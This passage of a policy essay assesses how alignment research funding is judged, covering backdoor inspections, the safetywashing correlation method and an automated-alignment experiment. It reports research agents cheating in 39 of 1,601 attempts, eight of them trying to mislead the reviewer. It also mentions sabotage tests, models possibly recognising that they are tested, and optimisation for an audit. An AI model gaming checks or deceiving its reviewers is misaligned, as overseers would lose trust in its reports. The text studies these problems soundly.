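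The standard requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are planted faults whose detection DARPA's AI Forge still treats as an open research problem. An assessor following the standard checks that the company has a technical plan and inspection records, but these don't show that the inspections would find a well-hidden backdoor. Better detection methods could make this requirement much more meaningful. Bei Jiang's work on rare failures, which Canada funds through the British project, could similarly improve tests that now stop at 1,000 questions.

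Britain has just put an additional £120 million into its AI Security Institute (AISI), partly for "developing technical standards to ensure risks are mitigated", according to HM Treasury, which doesn't name any standard or give a separate sum for the work. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, AISI says it wants to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", because risks now appear while companies are still developing a model, before anyone outside can use it. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, also reports that the guidance concerns problems during training and evaluation. The first British standards will therefore probably resemble the American practices for containing agents more than China's question bank.

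AISI also states that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers. It could hardly do so at present, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power even to make companies share their models. They report that safety organisations around the world already use AISI's testing software, so its methods can spread without a law. But AISI can't make an unwilling company test its models well. Australia's planned regulator could, and it would need technical rules to enforce, so practices that AISI develops as voluntary advice might become binding in Australia before they do in Britain.

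## How the programmes are judged

A regulator can fail a chatbot that gives too many bad answers, but nobody has a comparable test for a research programme. A minister who asks whether alignment funding has worked could mean four things: whether the money went to the right projects, whether the projects did what they promised, whether AI models became better aligned as a result, and whether the research would have happened without the grant. A programme can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example, if a team delivers every report on time about a method that no developer ever uses.

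### Was the money well allocated?

A funder can check its choices by asking a second panel to judge the same proposals. If two panels each picked 60 of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals at random, they would agree on about 36, so an overlap of 40 would be little better than chance. The funder can also keep the reviewers' scores and check years later whether the highest-scoring projects did best. AISI has published how many proposals reached each stage, which shows how selective the competition was but not whether it chose the right proposals.

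Official auditors mostly check whether accounts are fair and money was spent as Parliament intended. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, had no observations on the accounts in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). In its opinion, the accounts are fair and ARIA used the money for the intended purposes. An agency could receive the same opinion while funding bad science. AISI's spending is a small part of its department's accounts, and the National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* list includes a financial audit of those accounts from July 2026.

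The National Audit Office also examines value for money. Its report *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) covers 30 projects with an approved cost of £2.04 billion, and gives the number facing major problems that threaten their results. According to City AM's *UK research fund suffering from Labour's lack of strategy, watchdog says*, the head of the office wanted UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which runs those projects, to develop better data and define more clearly what its spending should achieve. There doesn't seem to be a similar audit of the Alignment Project or Safeguarded AI, which are much smaller.

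Politicians have mainly asked where the money goes. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026) records a minister repeating ARIA's assurance that over 80% of its funding goes to British teams. The share was about 85% in 2025–26, according to ARIA's annual report. This matters to taxpayers, but it doesn't measure the quality of the research, since a funder could reach 100% by rejecting all foreign teams, including the best in the world.

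### Did the projects meet their goals?

The easiest of the four questions to answer is whether a team delivered what it promised, because the funder can compare the two. AISI checks milestones and final reports, and Chinese project guides often set numerical targets. For DARPA's In the Moment programme, an experiment could test whether people delegate more to a system that decides as they would.

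ARIA introduced an annual evaluation of each programme in 2025–26, along with benchmarks for the progress and speed of projects. Its internal auditors gave their top rating to its controls for monitoring programmes and asked for one minor improvement. ARIA also responded to 96% of quarterly reports within 30 working days. This suggests that ARIA pays attention to its projects, which it must do to stop the weak ones, but outsiders can't tell from this how many projects met their goals. ARIA lists overly passive management of its portfolio among its top three strategic risks.

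To learn more, ARIA used its *Request for Proposal* (2025) to seek a contractor who would hold about 149 one-hour interviews, 120 of them with funded researchers, and find early signs of results. The report was for internal use only, but ARIA wanted it to include six to eight case studies that would also be useful for "story-telling purposes". Case studies can show the public what a success looks like, but not how common success is. In 2025, AISI published a review of its own work that includes a new research partnership with Google DeepMind, but the partnership's effect on any model is still unknown.

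Other British research funds have published more. UKRI, for example, released an evaluation of its Strategic Priorities Fund by the consultancy Technopolis. It included a baseline, an assessment of how the fund was working, early evidence of progress and recommendations. Most alignment grants are too recent for a full evaluation, but funders could already set a baseline for them.

The law that set up ARIA lets it favour research with a high risk of failure, so a very high success rate would probably mean that the teams' goals were too easy.

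### Would the work have happened anyway?

To find out what difference its money made, a funder has to compare the funded projects with something similar that got no money. Frontier Economics' *SIPF Baseline Report* (2023) shows how a funder might start. It describes conditions before another UKRI scheme, the Strength in Places Fund, took effect, and includes the projects' views on whether comparisons with other regions and sectors were feasible.

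AISI already has a comparison group in the 41 teams that it shortlisted but didn't fund. Suppose a survey found that 30 of them did their research anyway with other money. If the funded teams would have done so at the same rate, only about 16 of the 60 projects depended on the grant. Each of those projects would then have cost £1.7 million instead of £450,000.

Even that would probably overstate AISI's effect. The panel presumably rejected the weaker proposals, and strong teams find other funding more easily, so the number of additional projects could be below 16. Comparing only the teams just above and just below the cut-off would reduce this problem but leave very few teams to compare. A grant can still be useful even if it only brings the research forward by a year. The survey would be cheap, and AISI should do it while the rejected applicants still remember what they did next.

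### Did the methods make models better aligned?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI's own researchers, explains why this is so hard to find out. Nobody can safely put an advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm and see whether it does, so researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on deliberately flawed models, and signals from inside the network. Someone then has to judge what the proxy implies about the behaviour that matters, and experts can make the same mistake as each other without noticing.

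*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case. That is reassuring, but a funder can't use the result to measure whether a new training method is an improvement, because the count is already zero. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested.

Even when scores do improve, alignment research may not be the reason. A more capable model understands questions better and knows more facts, so it may do better on a safety test without any work on its safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to check for this. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. The method has three steps:

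1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale.
2. Combine them into one capability score per model. A statistical technique called principal component analysis chooses the weights that make the models differ as much as possible.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety test, and measure how similar the rankings are.

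The capability score of model i is

c(i) = Σⱼ w(j) z(i, j)

where z(i, j) is its rescaled result on test j and w(j) is the weight of that test. For the last step, Ren and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. If no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means opposite rankings. Take five imaginary models and two safety tests:

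| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Privacy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 41% | 78% |
| B | −1 | 48% | 66% |
| C | 0 | 60% | 59% |
| D | 1 | 55% | 83% |
| E | 3 | 71% | 70% |

The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that C and D swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the privacy test they add up to 18, so ρ is 0.1. A funder should therefore be suspicious when a grantee cites a newer model's higher truthfulness score as progress in alignment. A higher privacy score is more likely to reflect something other than capability.

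Ren and colleagues did this with 26 chatbots and 12 capability tests. They counted a correlation below 40% as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
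| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people like | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

A higher score always means safer behaviour here. The more capable models of 2024 tended to score lower on sycophancy, meaning they were more sycophantic. Results on the two tests of moral behaviour also differed greatly from those on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, so a model can get better at recognising what is right without becoming more likely to do it.

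As Ren and colleagues say, a low correlation doesn't prove that a safety test is good, because a test that gave random scores would have one too. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation above about 39% or below about −39% one time in 20. Their limit of 40% is therefore sensible, but results near it mean little.

A high correlation between a test's scores and models' general capability isn't always a problem. Ren and colleagues conclude that much research on scalable oversight is repackaged capability work, since tests such as QuALITY mostly measure capability. That criticism is fair when someone cites a model's raw score. But in a debate experiment, researchers measure how much a debate helps a weaker judge who hasn't read the text, and a high correlation across models doesn't invalidate that gain.

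A funder can best use the method by subtracting the part of a safety gain that capability explains. Suppose a safety score usually rises by five points for each extra point of capability. If a new model gains one point of capability and eight on the safety test, about three of those eight points could come from better alignment. A cleaner comparison is to train the same model with and without the new alignment method.

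Another problem, which Bowkis and colleagues consider especially dangerous, is combining the results of many projects as if they were independent. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and each of three tests always passes an aligned model but also passes a misaligned one 30% of the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all three, the chance that it is misaligned falls to 0.7%. If all three share the same blind spot, the second and third add no information, and the chance falls only to 7%. A funder with 60 encouraging reports could make this mistake on a larger scale, even if every report is correct.

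### Seven months in a fast-moving field

People also judge the programmes by their speed. UK AISI opened the Alignment Project's competition on 30 July 2025 and planned to tell applicants the result by 19 November. AISI announced the awards on 19 February 2026, 204 days after the opening.

One can compare this with how quickly AI improves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months. Over the 6.7 months between call and awards it would therefore grow by a factor of

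2^(6.7/4) ≈ 3.2

If the best model could do one-hour tasks when the call opened, a newer one could do three-hour tasks by the time the winners were notified. If AISI had kept to its timetable, task length would have less than doubled over that period.

The threefold figure is rough. METR estimated in January 2026 that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which would make the growth almost fivefold, while the slower trend since 2019 would make it twofold. METR also considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. More importantly, a threefold increase in task length doesn't make alignment three times harder or a research plan three times more out of date. Seven months may make a plan to test one particular model worthless, but they don't affect whether a theorem about persuasion is true.

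Grant length matters more than the wait for approval. At the same rate, task length grows 64-fold during a two-year project, so a funder that saves three months on its reviews but holds a team to its original plan gains little. ARIA can change its programmes halfway through, which probably offers better protection than faster reviews. The charity that approved Resolution's grant in six weeks is not a fair comparison for AISI, because it was considering one organisation whose founders were already well known in the field.

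### When AI does the research

As models learn to do longer tasks, they can do some of the research that governments pay people for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in August with agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models are good at alignment.

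They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests. For each failure, four agents first reviewed the published research. Five other agents then spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods, trying each on a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip, and sharing the results. The agents could not use a stronger model to write the training data and never saw the test questions.

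For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The score for each failure was the geometric mean of the gap closed on its three to five tests. With two tests, a method that closes 25% of the gap on one and 4% on the other scores √(0.25 × 0.04), or 10%. A method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero, so the scoring rewards methods that work on every test. Methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions were disqualified.

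The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Their top methods also worked on an extra test the agents hadn't known about, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the models did better on almost every failure. Each comparison starts from the same model, so a difference in capability is unlikely to explain the improvements.

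Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety $150 an hour, for up to eight hours, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. One human idea could cost $1,200. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the cost of the chips.

The comparison favours the agents because they could try something, see the score and improve it, while the people could hand in only one idea. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and luck moved each score by about two points, the top-scoring one would look roughly five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest between people and machines.

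A second finding depends less on that contest. The agents did about equally well in 30 new runs that started from a human idea and another 30 in which they chose their own direction. So there is little reason to give somebody a grant just to suggest ways of improving scores on existing tests. Unfortunately, such projects do well in a competition like AISI's, which asks for feasible plans and clear outputs.

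People still supplied much of what the agents needed. On sycophancy, 98% of the automated methods built on one published approach. Without the literature review, the agents closed 21% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29%, although Chen and colleagues tried this only once. The agents also need tests to optimise against, but nobody has tests for failures that haven't appeared yet, and very rare failures are hard to measure. Chen and colleagues want more research on estimating rare risks, which Bei Jiang is doing with Canadian funding.

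Someone also has to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. The cheating was fairly easy to detect because the rules and the tests were clear. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about research without a clear right answer. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human would, and copies of one model tend to share them.

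In a last experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit throughout, so the 65% may partly reflect training for that audit.

This makes people more valuable to public funders for some jobs and less for others. A £450,000 grant to adjust models to known tests now looks like poor value. The same money could pay someone to design a test for a new failure, prove that a method can't work, or check what the agents produce.

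### Are the programmes too small to matter?

Announcements often mix annual budgets with totals for several years, which makes the programmes hard to compare. The table keeps them apart, with dollars converted at $1.33 to the pound:

| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending or budget in one year** | | |
| Open Philanthropy, 2024 | about £9 million | Technical alignment and oversight projects |
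| ARIA, 2024–25 | £2.3 million | Mathematics for Safe AI, the area that includes Safeguarded AI |
| ARIA, 2025–26 | £14.6 million | The same area |
| AISI, 2025–26 | £66 million | All its work, including safety tests |
| **Totals beyond one year, or for an unstated period** | | |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | £27 million | Grants of up to two years |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2027 | £59 million | The whole programme |
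| AI Forge, June 2026 | about £30 million | Number of years not given |
| Resolution, 2026 | up to £120 million | A charity's grant to one non-profit |

In July 2025, Transformer wrote that the Alignment Project's first £15 million was small compared with the £59 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The Alignment Project has since grown to £27 million over two years, and the difference in annual funding is now much smaller, at £13.5 million a year against about £17 million a year for Safeguarded AI over three and a half years. Budgets also don't show how much has been spent so far. By March 2026, halfway through Safeguarded AI, ARIA had recorded £16.9 million of spending in this area, less than 30% of the programme's budget.

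The biggest gap in the table is what companies spend on aligning their own models. They don't seem to publish this, only some of what they give away, such as the £5.6 million from OpenAI that the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced. If one company employed 50 alignment researchers at £600,000 each, including their computing, it would spend £30 million a year, more than twice the Alignment Project's annual rate. Both the number of researchers and the cost of each are guesses.

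A sceptic can argue that public programmes are too small to matter, because several companies could each outspend them and only the companies can apply a new method to the leading models.

Supporters reply that the programmes fund approaches the companies neglect. The winners of UK AISI's competition came from fields such as economics, learning theory and cognitive science, and much of their work needs few chips. A small fund can also succeed even if most of its projects fail. If each of 60 projects had an independent 2% chance of producing a method that developers adopt, the chance of at least one success would be 70%, although on average about 59 would fail. Chen and colleagues' experiment gives the reply some support, because their agents mostly stuck to the dominant approach in the literature, and someone has to fund the alternatives before agents can read about them.

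An idea that companies have neglected isn't necessarily promising, since they may have expected it to fail. Neglect is also becoming a weaker reason to fund the kind of theory that AISI's alignment team used to do, now that a charity is paying Resolution to do it. Public money will probably make more difference in subjects that neither the companies nor the large charities have taken up. To find out whether it does, funders would have to ask developers which of the funded methods they use.
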